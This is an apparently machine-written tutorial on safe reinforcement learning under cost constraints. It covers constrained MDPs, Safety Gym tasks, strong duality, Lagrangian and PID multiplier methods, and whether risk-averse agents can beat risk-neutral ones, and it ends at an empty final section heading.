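# Safe reinforcement learning with cost constraints, and how risk-averse objectives compare with risk-neutral ones

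## An agent with a reward to maximise and a cost to limit

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that scores the result, and gradually changes its behaviour to raise the scores. Engineers have used the method to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, which measures harm or counts broken rules. In its most common form, the designer sets a limit on the average harm and looks for the behaviour that scores best within that limit.

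Most methods judge an agent only by its average reward and average harm. Some researchers instead train agents to avoid risk, and a few of them report that these agents earn more reward for the same average harm. That would be surprising, because caution usually reduces reward.

### States, actions, rewards and costs

*A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) introduces the subject with a robot that must cross a grid from square (0,0) to square (2,2). The robot's position is the *state*, and a move to a neighbouring square is an *action*. A move can fail, for example when a wheel slips and the robot stays where it is, so an action leads to a given next state only with some probability. After each move the robot receives a *reward*, perhaps −1 for the time spent and +10 on arrival. An *episode* is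 one run from the start to the goal or to a time limit, and the *return* is the sum of its rewards.

A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. It is more useful than a fixed list of moves because it also covers squares the robot reaches by accident.

A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The ordinary problem is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average over the randomness in the policy and the environment. Many formulations also discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value.

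Now suppose that the shortest route crosses a square where people work. The designer records a *cost* of 1 for each step the robot spends there and 0 for every other step, and keeps this tally apart from the reward. A *constrained MDP* is an MDP with one or more such costs and a *budget* for each. With a single cost and a budget d, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d,$$

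where r_t and c_t are the reward and the cost at step t. If d is 0.5, a policy that spends one step in the work area in half of its episodes uses up the whole budget. The usual reference for the mathematics is Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained MDPs. Twenty years later Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed it as the standard formalism for agents that must stay safe while they learn.

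### Why the cost has its own budget

A designer could do without the budget and simply subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every unit of cost. The announcement of OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) explains the trouble with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and sets it too low, reckless driving pays. With a constraint, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure raises or lowers the fine until the car meets it. (That adjustable fine is the *multiplier*, written λ.)

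Ray and colleagues point out that nobody can work out the right penalty from the safety requirement before training. Too small a penalty produces unsafe behaviour, and too large a penalty can stop the agent from learning anything. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) give an example from a neighbouring problem, training a neural network in which at least half of the parameters had to be zero. A systematic search for a suitable penalty took seven full training runs, while a constrained method can meet the requirement in one.

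Ramirez and colleagues also argue that constraints improve accountability. Outsiders can check whether the finished system meets a stated limit, and anyone who relaxes the limit does so visibly. Lowering a penalty coefficient also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning. A language model that should never give unsafe answers may then give a few in exchange for slightly more helpfulness, although nobody stated that trade-off. They do not want constraints everywhere, since penalties suit soft preferences. A model that meets a constraint on its training data can also still break it on new data.

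Ray and colleagues linked constraints to AI safety because they expected agents to move out of simulators and learn in the real world, where a mistake during learning can injure someone or damage a power grid. They also addressed an objection from alignment research, the field concerned with making AI systems act as their users intend. The objection is that constraints may only move the problem elsewhere, because somebody has to write the cost function and a faulty one gives an unsafe agent. They replied that techniques for learning rewards from human judgements can also learn costs, and that a rule such as "do not strike a person" should carry over from one job to the next, while a reward for assembling widgets would not. The point about transfer was a conjecture, and their experiments used only hand-written costs, so the objection still stands.

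### How training changes a policy

In current work the policy is usually a neural network. It takes in a description of the state and puts out a probability distribution over actions. For a robot with continuous controls, that means an average setting and a spread for each motor. Training alternates between running the policy to collect episodes and adjusting the network's parameters, θ. The *policy gradient* is the direction of adjustment that raises expected return fastest. From N episodes, one can estimate it as

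$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})\,A_{i,t}.$$

The gradient term points towards parameters that make action a more likely in state s. The factor A, the *advantage*, measures how much better the action turned out than the policy's usual result from that state. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative one less likely.

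To estimate the usual result, the algorithm trains a second network, the *critic*, to predict the return from each state. If the critic predicts 6, and the robot turns right and then collects 8, the advantage of turning right is 2. Subtracting the prediction removes much of the noise from the estimate. Constrained training often uses a critic for cost too. For example, *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues, 2022) fits one critic to reward and another to cost, and combines them with λ as the exchange rate.

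A policy gradient is reliable only near the policy that collected the episodes. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO; Schulman and colleagues, 2017) keeps the new policy close to the old one by *clipping*. For each recorded action, PPO divides the new probability by the old one and multiplies this ratio by the advantage. It then repeats the calculation with the ratio limited to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and optimises the smaller of the two results. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses ε = 0.2 in its benchmark, so an action with a positive advantage whose old probability was 10% brings no further gain once its new probability passes 12%. Clipping lets PPO reuse each batch of experience for many small updates.

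Plain PPO ignores cost. On a simple navigation task with a cost budget of 25, Ji and colleagues measured an average return of 26.3 and an average cost of 48.2 for PPO. A constrained method that adjusts its penalty during training had a return of 19.0 and a cost of 22.9.

### Single episodes and the training period

Under that budget of 25, one policy might incur a cost of 25 in every episode, while another incurs none in nine episodes out of ten and 250 in the tenth. Both have an average cost of 25, so both satisfy the constraint, though most people would consider the second more dangerous.

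Trained agents behave a little like this. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained a simulated car under an ordinary limit on expected cost. Its average cost was just under the budget, but individual episodes often went over, some to more than twice the budget. When they instead constrained the expected amount by which the cost exceeded the budget, the excess almost vanished, for a relatively small loss of return. Bloor and colleagues say that limits on averages are typically insufficient for engineering systems. A plant operator is more likely to want the temperature below a critical value with, say, 99% probability at every step.

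The timing of violations also matters, because a finished policy can stay within budget after a training period full of accidents. Ray and colleagues therefore measured the *cost rate*, the total cost accumulated during training divided by the total number of steps. Their episodes lasted 1,000 steps, so a budget of 25 corresponds to a rate of 0.025. They trained their simpler robots for 10 million steps, so a run exactly on target would still contain 250,000 unsafe steps, which are harmless in a simulator.

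As its proposers acknowledge, the cost rate can be the same for a run that swings between very safe and very dangerous behaviour as for a steady one. Many comparisons leave the cost rate out. According to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), benchmark studies commonly look only at the return and cost of the final policy. When a paper reports that a method "satisfies the constraint", it usually means that the finished policy's average cost is within the limit. The cost may still have exceeded the limit in single episodes or during training.

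### Three meanings of "risk-averse"

A risk-neutral agent ranks policies by their averages. "Risk-averse" has at least three meanings, and much confusion comes from running them together.

**Risk aversion about reward** makes low-return episodes count for more than high-return ones in the objective. Suppose one route always returns 5, while another returns 12 half the time and 0 otherwise. The risky route has the higher average, 6, but a sufficiently risk-averse agent takes the safe one. Markowitz and colleagues train risk-averse agents with *pessimistic weighting*, which weights each episode's contribution to the policy update according to its reward rank.

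**Risk aversion about cost** makes the constraint stricter without changing the objective. The designer might limit the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes, a measure called *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), or, as Moghimi and Ávila Pires do, the amount by which cost exceeds the budget.

**Risk aversion about the learner's own estimates** concerns ignorance more than chance. The closest distinction in Bloor and colleagues is between randomness inside a known model and doubt about whether the model is accurate. More experience will not make the robot's wheels slip less if they are known to slip one time in ten. But if the robot has crossed a square only twice, its estimate of the danger there may be wrong, and a cautious algorithm assumes the worse end of the plausible range until it has more data.

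An agent that avoids risk in its return can still behave unsafely. If the reward does not include cost, a robot that drives through the work area in every episode may have a steady return, so an objective that is risk-averse only about return does not discourage this behaviour. For a related reason, Ray and colleagues rejected using risk measures on return to make agents safe. They argued that these measures conflate task performance with safety.

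Yet researchers have claimed better performance from both kinds of risk aversion. Markowitz and colleagues report that risk aversion about reward led to more reward at the same average cost. Moghimi and Ávila Pires note that earlier attempts to enforce stricter cost constraints also raised scores on benchmarks based on averages. Because these results concern different changes to the problem, evidence for one does not support the other.

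### The Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium tasks

Much of the evidence comes from two related sets of simulated robot tasks. OpenAI released the first, Safety Gym, in 2019, and by 2022 it was among the most popular public benchmarks in the field, according to the survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022). A group at Peking University rebuilt it as Safety-Gymnasium, which uses physics software that is still maintained and adds robots and tasks.

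Most experiments use two robots, Point and Car. Point moves in a plane, with one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two independently driven wheels and a third that rolls freely, so it must coordinate both motors even to go straight. A four-legged robot, Doggo, is harder to train, and Markowitz and colleagues left it out to save computing time. Each robot senses nearby objects through simulated lidar, and the layout changes randomly each episode.

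In Goal the robot drives to a marked spot, in Button it presses the highlighted button, and in Push it moves a box to a target. A new target appears after each success. The documentation of Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* task gives the reward at each step as (D_last − D_now)β, the distance gained since the previous step times a constant, plus a bonus on arrival. Safety-Gymnasium's *Button* uses the same formula for the distance to the button, and Safety-Gymnasium's *Push* adds a term for the distance between box and target. Level 0 contains nothing unsafe. The other levels contain these sources of cost:

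| Task | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 8 hazards | 10 hazards, 10 vases |
| Button | 4 hazards, 4 gremlins, wrong buttons | 8 hazards, 6 gremlins, wrong buttons |
| Push | 2 hazards | 4 hazards, 4 pillars |

Hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can drive through but should not. Vases are fragile blocks, pillars are fixed obstacles, and gremlins are objects that move around. In the original Safety Gym experiments, any step with at least one unsafe contact or entry incurred a cost of 1, so a budget of 25 allowed 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode on average. The extra clutter at level 2 makes the cost much higher. For plain PPO with the Point robot on Goal, Ji and colleagues measured an average cost of 48 at level 1 and 159 at level 2.

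Safety-Gymnasium also has velocity tasks, in which simulated walkers and swimmers earn reward for speed but must stay within a speed limit. On these tasks, PPO with an adjustable penalty cut cost by 98% and reward by 45%. Ji and colleagues warn that results from any of these simulations may not transfer well to real machines.

The cost budget, d, differs between papers. Ray et al. and Ji et al. set d = 25 for every task. Markowitz et al. used the six level-2 tasks for Point and Car, and set d to half the cost that an unconstrained agent would incur. A higher return in one paper than in another may therefore be due only to a larger budget.

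## The best possible trade-off between reward and expected cost

When a problem is small and its transition probabilities are known, one can calculate the best policy under a cost budget exactly. The calculation also gives the trade-off curve, which is the highest expected reward attainable at each level of expected cost, so no trained agent can exceed it.

### One choice between three speeds

Suppose that a robot's only choice in each episode is its speed. Slow speed gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 0, medium speed gives a reward of 4 and a cost of 2, and fast speed gives a reward of 10 and a cost of 10. The expected cost must be at most 5.

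If the robot has to do the same thing every time, it should go at medium speed, because fast breaks the budget and slow earns less. But medium leaves 3 units of budget unused, and the robot can spend them by going fast now and then. If it goes fast with probability p and at medium speed otherwise, its expected cost is 2(1 − p) + 10p. This reaches 5 when p = 0.375, and the expected reward is then

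$$0.625 \times 4 + 0.375 \times 10 = 6.25.$$

Mixing slow and fast equally is worse, because it also has an expected cost of 5 but an expected reward of only 5.5. Moving from slow to medium adds 1.5 units of reward per unit of cost, while moving from medium to fast adds 0.75, so as the cost limit rises, the robot should switch fully from slow to medium before it starts going fast. The trade-off curve therefore rises in a straight line from a reward of 1 at cost 0 to a reward of 4 at cost 2, and then in a less steep line to a reward of 10 at cost 10.

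Carrara, Laroche and colleagues (2019), in *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space*, built an algorithm around this rule. It finds the neighbouring corners of the curve whose costs, c₁ and c₂, lie on either side of the budget d, and chooses the higher-cost option with probability (d − c₁)/(c₂ − c₁). Here that is (5 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 0.375 again. The best policy is random only because the budget falls between two corners. With a budget of exactly 2, the robot would always go at medium speed.

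Under this policy, each episode has a cost of either 2 or 10, and the 37.5% of episodes with a cost of 10 exceed the budget. A limit on the cost of the worst episodes might rule the policy out.

### Counting visits

The arithmetic is harder with many states, because early choices affect which later choices the robot faces. For example, suppose the robot can reach two junctions in a row. It earns 1 if it turns right at both, and any left turn ends the episode with nothing. If it turns right with probability p at each junction, its expected reward is p². Always turning right earns 1 and never turning right earns 0, but the policy halfway between them, with p = 0.5, earns 0.25 instead of 0.5, so expected reward is not linear in the policy's probabilities.

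It is linear in the number of visits. The *occupancy measure* of a policy π is the expected number of times that the robot is in state s and takes action a:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = \sum_t \gamma^t \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

Here γ is the discount factor, which is 1 if the problem has no discounting. Every visit brings the reward r(s,a) and the cost c(s,a), so the expected return R(π) and the expected cost C(π) are

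$$R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a), \qquad C(\pi) = \sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a).$$

If we average the visit counts of the two junction policies, the robot reaches the first junction once and turns right there half the time. It reaches the second junction 0.5 times on average and always turns right there. Some policy behaves in exactly this way, and it earns 0.5. In general, any average of occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some policy. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) includes a proof for continuous states, such as a robot's position and speed.

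Not every table of numbers is a possible set of visit counts, since the robot can act in a state only as often as it gets there. Altman's 1999 book adds this requirement to the budget and obtains a linear programme, a problem whose objective and constraints are all linear:

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{\mu \ge 0}\quad & \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,c(s,a) \le d,\\
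& \sum_a \mu(s,a) = \rho(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,\mu(s',a') \quad \text{for every } s.
\end{aligned}$$

Here ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s. The last line sets the visits to each state equal to the starts there plus the transitions into it. The policy for a given solution takes each action in a state with probability proportional to its count, as in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026). If episodes have a time limit, the state must include the time.

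Standard software solves such programmes, but there is one variable for every pair of state and action, and the transition probabilities must be known, which rules out this method for a robot with lidar. The programme is still useful for showing how much randomness an optimal policy needs. A linear programme that has a solution has one at a corner of the permitted region, where there are at most as many non-zero variables as constraints, not counting the requirement that μ be non-negative. There is one constraint for each state and one for the budget. Every state that the robot visits needs at least one non-zero variable, so at most one state can have two. An optimal policy therefore needs to choose at random in at most one state, and only between two actions there. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) credits this result to Feinberg and Shwartz.

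In an ordinary MDP, one can work backwards from the end and pick the best action in each state separately. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* that this fails in a constrained MDP. The states share one cost budget, so whether the robot can take a risky action in one state depends on how much cost it expects to incur in the others.

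### The multiplier as a price

Learning algorithms usually approach the problem through the *Lagrangian*, which charges the agent a price λ for each unit of cost above the budget and credits it for each unit below:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

For a fixed λ, maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. Let D(λ) be the maximum. For any policy within budget, L is at least as high as the policy's reward, so D(λ) is at least as high as the best reward that the budget permits. Every λ therefore gives an upper bound on that reward, and the *dual problem* is to find the λ with the lowest bound.

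In the three-speed example, the bound is the highest net score plus 5λ:

| λ | Slow, net of price | Medium, net of price | Fast, net of price | Bound D(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 7 |

The lowest bound is 6.25, which equals the reward of the best policy. When the two are equal, the problem has *strong duality*, or a zero duality gap. They are equal here only because policies can be random. If the robot had to make the same choice every time, its best reward would be 4, but the lowest bound would still be 6.25.

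Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the agreement holds for constrained MDPs in general, even though the problem is not convex in the policy. Their argument rests on the shape of the trade-off curve. Write F(c) for its height at cost c, and take two policies that reach the curve at different costs. Some policy has the average of their visit counts, and therefore the average of their rewards and costs. The curve must be at least as high there as the straight line between the two points, so it never bends upwards. For a curve of this shape, one can draw a straight line that touches it at the budget d and lies nowhere below it. If λ* is the slope of the line, then for every policy

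$$R(\pi) \le F(C(\pi)) \le F(d) + \lambda^*\big(C(\pi) - d\big).$$

Moving the last term to the left gives L(π, λ*) ≤ F(d) for every policy π, so D(λ*) ≤ F(d). Since D(λ*) is also an upper bound on F(d), the two are equal.

The slope is the rate at which the best reward rises as the budget increases. In the example, raising the budget from 5 to 6 raises the best reward by 0.75, to 7.

The proof needs a line that is not vertical, and *Slater's condition* guarantees one. It requires at least one policy whose expected cost is strictly below the budget. In *LOLLA* (2026), a system that adapts wireless links, always choosing the lowest transmission setting has a cost near zero, so the condition holds automatically. If a policy below the budget has reward R₀ and cost C₀, the optimal multiplier λ* is at most (F(d) − R₀)/(d − C₀). For medium speed, this limit is (6.25 − 4)/(5 − 2) = 0.75. With a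 budget of 0, only the slow option is permitted, and no policy has an expected cost below the budget. The example still has no gap, but every multiplier from 1.5 upwards is optimal.

Strong duality also depends on expected values. In *Online Learning in risk-sensitive constrained MDP*, Ghosh and Moharrami (2025) replace the expectation in the constraint with a measure that gives extra weight to rare bad outcomes. The constraint is then no longer linear in the visit counts, and strong duality may fail. It can also fail when the agent must plan for the worst of several possible sets of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example of a duality gap that vanishes once the transition probabilities are certain.

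### Why the right price is not enough

At λ = 0.75, medium and fast have the same net score of 2.5. They must be equal, because if either scored higher, the agent could raise L by always choosing it, and the mixture would not be a maximum. But every other mixture of the two then has the same net score as the 37.5% mixture, including those that break the budget. With a slightly lower λ the agent always goes fast, and with a slightly higher one it always chooses medium, so no fixed penalty singles out the best policy.

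Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give a multi-step example. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can return or stay. Choosing between the two options with a fair coin at every step solves the problem. Suppose the designer instead rewards the agent with 1 for each step at the base and a fixed amount for each step in a region. If both amounts are below 1, the agent returns to the base as often as it can and spends half its time there. If one is above 1 and higher than the other, the agent stays in that region forever. If both are exactly 1, which are the optimal multipliers, every policy earns the same, so knowing these multipliers does not help to identify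 the optimal policy.

This difficulty is common. With the multiplier fixed, maximising the Lagrangian is an ordinary MDP, so at least one optimal policy involves no randomness. A constrained MDP often needs a random policy, which can maximise the same Lagrangian only if the Lagrangian has several maximisers. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that guarantees for methods that learn the multiplier therefore typically apply to a mixture of all the policies produced during training, although in practice people use the last one.

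### Neural networks

Strong duality holds when optimizing over all possible policies, but a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues considered networks that can match any policy's action probabilities to within an error ε in every state. Solving the dual problem with such a network loses an amount of reward at most proportional to ε, and the constant of proportionality grows as the discount factor approaches 1.

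As they acknowledge, most networks in use do not meet this requirement, because they output only an average action and sometimes a spread. If the robot's speed were a continuous control, such a network could centre a bell-shaped distribution between medium and fast, but it could not assign probability to only those two speeds.

Paternain and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which an agent had to cross a river by a safe bridge or a shorter, unsafe one, and had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When they found the best path exactly for each multiplier, the duality gap effectively vanished. When they took a single policy-gradient step per multiplier, the gap shrank more slowly. They then forced neighbouring squares to share the same action probabilities. Larger groups of squares widened the gap, and with very large groups the agent could not learn a successful policy.

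The guarantee for networks also assumes that the learning algorithm comes close to the true maximum for each multiplier. The theory does not ensure this for a large network, and risk-averse and risk-neutral training may differ in how close they come.

### No policy can beat the risk-neutral optimum

F(c) is the highest expected reward among all policies with an expected cost of at most c, and the risk-neutral optimum with budget c achieves it. Any policy with an expected cost of c is one of these policies, so however risk-averse it is, it cannot have a higher expected reward than the risk-neutral optimum.

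This proof does not use duality, and it applies to both kinds of risk aversion. An agent that is risk-averse about reward chooses a different policy from the same set. Risk aversion about cost makes the constraint stricter, which removes policies from the set and so cannot raise the maximum expected reward. Memory cannot raise it either. An agent that becomes cautious after a bad start may have a less variable return, but some policy without memory has the same expected visit counts, and so the same expected reward and cost. If two learners use the same type of network, the proof also holds within the set of policies that network can represent.

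Even so, a risk-averse learner may score higher in an experiment. One reason is that the risk-neutral learner has not found its optimum. A learner that never discovers medium speed might choose slow and fast equally often and earn 5.5, while one that explores better earns 6.25 at the same cost. Markowitz and colleagues attribute the gains in their results to better exploration and to a continual focus on situations that the agent handles badly. If they are right, risk aversion helps the agent learn, and a risk-neutral learner with better exploration could do as well.

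Another possibility is that training and testing measure reward differently. Suppose that two routes have equal cost, and that one gives a reward of 6 immediately while the other gives 10 after 100 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later reward is worth only 3.7, so a perfect risk-neutral optimiser takes the 6. If testing uses undiscounted rewards, an agent that takes the 10 will score higher. Markowitz and colleagues, for example, state their objective in terms of total episode reward but train on discounted sums. They acknowledge that discounting, clipping and using the critic's predictions may each add bias. Pessimistic weighting still depends on total episode reward, so the bias may differ between risk-averse and risk-neutral agents.

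One agent can also appear better than another because it incurs more cost. In the three-speed example, an agent that overshoots the budget by 1 gains 0.75 in reward. Overshoots in experiments can be much larger. In *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026), an agent with an adjustable penalty learned a simulated racing task under budgets of 15, 25 and 35. Its return was about 63.8 each time. Its cost was between 40.7 and 46.5, which exceeded every budget, and was not lowest under the tightest one.

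The remaining explanation is chance. In about one in five tests of 100 episodes, the best policy in the three-speed example averages a reward above 6.5 because it happens to go fast more often than usual. Its measured cost is also higher in those tests, which is a good reason to report both reward and cost. Differences between training runs add more noise.

### Comparing agents at equal cost

Researchers often compare the rewards of two agents given the same threshold d. Suppose that in the three-speed example d is 5, one agent always chooses medium, and the other uses the best mixture. Their rewards are 4 and 6.25, so the first looks much worse. But its realised cost is 2, and no policy earns more than 4 at that cost, so its trade-off is also optimal, at a different point on the curve.

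Comparing agents at the same cost threshold helps someone who must set a budget and deploy the result, since an agent that leaves budget unused gives up reward. Showing that risk-averse agents earn more reward *at the same cost* requires comparing them at the same realised cost. Markowitz and colleagues report higher rewards "at the prescribed allowable cost", so a reader has to check that the measured costs also match.

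Measured costs rarely match exactly, but one can train the risk-neutral agent under several budgets and plot its expected reward against its expected cost. *SHAPO* (2026) makes this type of comparison by varying the multiplier's starting value, although its horizontal axis shows the cost rate during training, not the finished policy's cost. Any point on a straight line between two risk-neutral points is also attainable, because one can pick one of the two policies at random before each episode. Suppose a risk-neutral agent earns 12 at a cost of 20, and 16 at a cost of 30. Tossing a coin to choose between the two policies earns an average of 14 at an average cost of 25, so a risk-averse agent that earns 13 at that cost has not improved on them. It would have to earn more than 14, by a margin larger than the variation between training runs. Both agents should be tested on undiscounted reward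 and cost over many new episodes.

The coin toss is only for comparing averages. Lu and colleagues warn that a single policy drawn from a mixture may violate the constraint badly. In this example, the second policy exceeds a budget of 25 by 5 on average.

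## Learning how heavily to penalise cost

The right multiplier λ is the slope of the trade-off curve between reward and cost at the budget. Nobody knows this curve before training, so most constrained methods adjust λ while the policy learns.

### The primal-dual loop

The standard procedure repeats three steps until training ends:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and average their costs.
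2. Raise λ if the average cost exceeds the budget d, and lower it otherwise.
3. Improve the policy on reward minus λ times cost.

In optimisation theory the policy is the *primal* variable and the multiplier the *dual* one, so this is a *primal-dual* method. With the step sizes η_λ and η_θ, the updates in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) amount to

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta_\lambda\,(C(\pi_\theta) - d)\big), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta_\theta \nabla_\theta\big(R(\pi_\theta) - \lambda\, C(\pi_\theta)\big).$$

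Take the robot with three speeds and a budget of 5. Suppose that η_λ is 0.1, that λ starts at 0, and that in step 3 the robot switches completely to the best speed for the new λ. Its first rounds are:

| Round | Speed | Cost | New λ | Best speed at new λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fast | 10 | 0.5 | fast |
| 2 | fast | 10 | 1.0 | medium |
| 3 | medium | 2 | 0.7 | fast |
| 4 | fast | 10 | 1.2 | medium |
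| 5 | medium | 2 | 0.9 | medium |
| 6 | medium | 2 | 0.6 | fast |

After round 10, λ is back at 1.0, and the robot repeats rounds 3 to 10 forever. It goes fast in three of those eight rounds, or 37.5% of the time, which is exactly the best mixture. But in any single round the policy is either "always fast", which uses twice the budget, or "always medium", which leaves 3 units of the budget unused. Deploying the latest policy therefore gives one of these two instead of the mixture.

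With a neural network, which changes more gradually than this robot, the result depends on how fast λ changes compared with the policy. According to *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for the widely used software library OmniSafe, a high starting value or learning rate for λ may lead to low reward, and a low one may lead to budget violations. In 2005 Vivek Borkar proved that λ converges to its optimal value if it is updated on a slower timescale than the policy and the critic.

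### RCPO and PPO-Lagrangian

Two well-known algorithms use this loop and differ in where they subtract the cost. In 2018 Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor introduced Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO). As Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, RCPO builds the cost into the reward, so that the agent learns from a single combined signal. It updates its components at different speeds and comes with a proof of convergence. (CRiSP, a later method for training risk-averse agents, builds on RCPO.)

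PPO-Lagrangian keeps reward and cost apart for longer. It trains one critic for each and combines them only when it updates the policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes it as PPO's clipped objective with the ordinary advantage replaced by

$$A_\lambda(s,a) = A_R(s,a) - \lambda\,A_C(s,a),$$

where A_R and A_C are the advantages for reward and cost. Suppose that turning right brings 2 more reward than the policy's usual result from that state, and 3 more cost. At λ = 0.5 the combined advantage is 0.5, so the robot becomes more likely to turn right. At λ = 1 it is −1, and the robot becomes less likely to.

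Separate critics for reward and cost are useful when λ changes, because both remain valid for the same policy at any λ. A single critic trained to predict r − λc is out of date as soon as λ changes and needs new training before its predictions are accurate again. The drawback of separate critics is that they add a second network with its own errors.

Large multipliers cause problems in both algorithms because they make the policy's updates large. A common remedy is to divide the whole objective by 1 + λ, which gives reward the weight 1/(1 + λ) and cost the weight λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 3, these weights are 25% and 75%. The overall size of the updates then stays about the same as λ grows.

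### Fixed and automatic multipliers

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) tested whether it would be better to fix λ from the start if the best value were known. Their EurIPS workshop paper, *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used four Safety-Gymnasium tasks: Goal, Button, Push and Circle. In Circle, the robot drives around a circle without leaving a permitted zone. They trained PPO agents with many fixed values of λ, ten runs for each, and plotted the return and cost for each value. They took the best fixed λ to be the one at which the average cost met the budget of 25.

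That value differed from task to task, and the paper found no general rule for guessing it. A higher λ reduced return and a lower λ pushed cost over the budget, so only a narrow range of values gave both high return and acceptable cost.

The automatic update matched the best fixed value on Goal and Circle and did better on Button and Push. No schedule for λ can take an agent above the trade-off curve, so the agents with a fixed λ must have ended below it on those last two tasks. Spoor and colleagues attribute the difference to the very different paths the two kinds of agent take through training. One plausible explanation is that a multiplier that starts low lets the robot learn to press buttons before cost matters much, while a fixed penalty discourages it from approaching them at all.

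### Why cost and multiplier oscillate

Spoor and colleagues also found that the automatic multiplier often swung up and down during training. The three-speed example shows why, even for a robot that changes gradually. Let p be its probability of going fast instead of at medium speed. Its expected reward is 4 + 6p and its expected cost 2 + 8p, so the cost exceeds the budget by e = 8p − 3. If the policy follows its gradient at speed a and the multiplier follows its own at speed b, then

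$$\frac{dp}{dt} = a\,(6 - 8\lambda), \qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt} = b\,e, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad \frac{d^2e}{dt^2} = -64\,ab\,e.$$

The last equation also describes a weight on a frictionless spring, which never comes to rest. λ rises as long as the cost is above budget, so it peaks just as the cost gets back to the budget. At that point λ is too high, and the robot becomes more cautious than it needs to be. λ then falls while the cost is below budget, and is too low by the time the cost rises back to the budget.

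Control engineers know this pattern. The plain update adds up all past excesses, λ = λ₀ + η_λ(e₁ + e₂ + …), and a controller that responds to such a running total is an *integral* controller. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, made this connection and added the two other parts of the standard industrial controller, a *proportional* and a *derivative* term. In the version that Spoor and colleagues tested,

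$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\ K_P\,e_k + K_I\,I_k + K_D\,D_k\big).$$

Here e_k is the current excess over the budget, I_k is the running total of excesses (never below zero), and D_k is the latest rise in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The three constants K, called *gains*, set the weight of each term.

In the spring example, adding the proportional term gives

$$\frac{d^2e}{dt^2} = -64\,a\Big(K_P\frac{de}{dt} + K_I\,e\Big).$$

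The new part, with de/dt, acts like friction, so the swings die out. The proportional term would not be enough alone, because the excess is zero at the best mixture, which would make λ zero when it needs to be 0.75. Only the running total can hold λ at that value. The derivative term raises λ when the cost is climbing, before it has passed the budget.

Suppose the budget is 25 and the cost falls from 45 to 30. A plain multiplier still rises, because the cost is still over budget. With K_P = 0.1 and K_I = 0.01, the proportional part of λ falls from 2 to 0.5 while the integral part grows by only 0.05, so λ falls overall and the penalty eases before the cost has dropped too far.

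### How well PID control works

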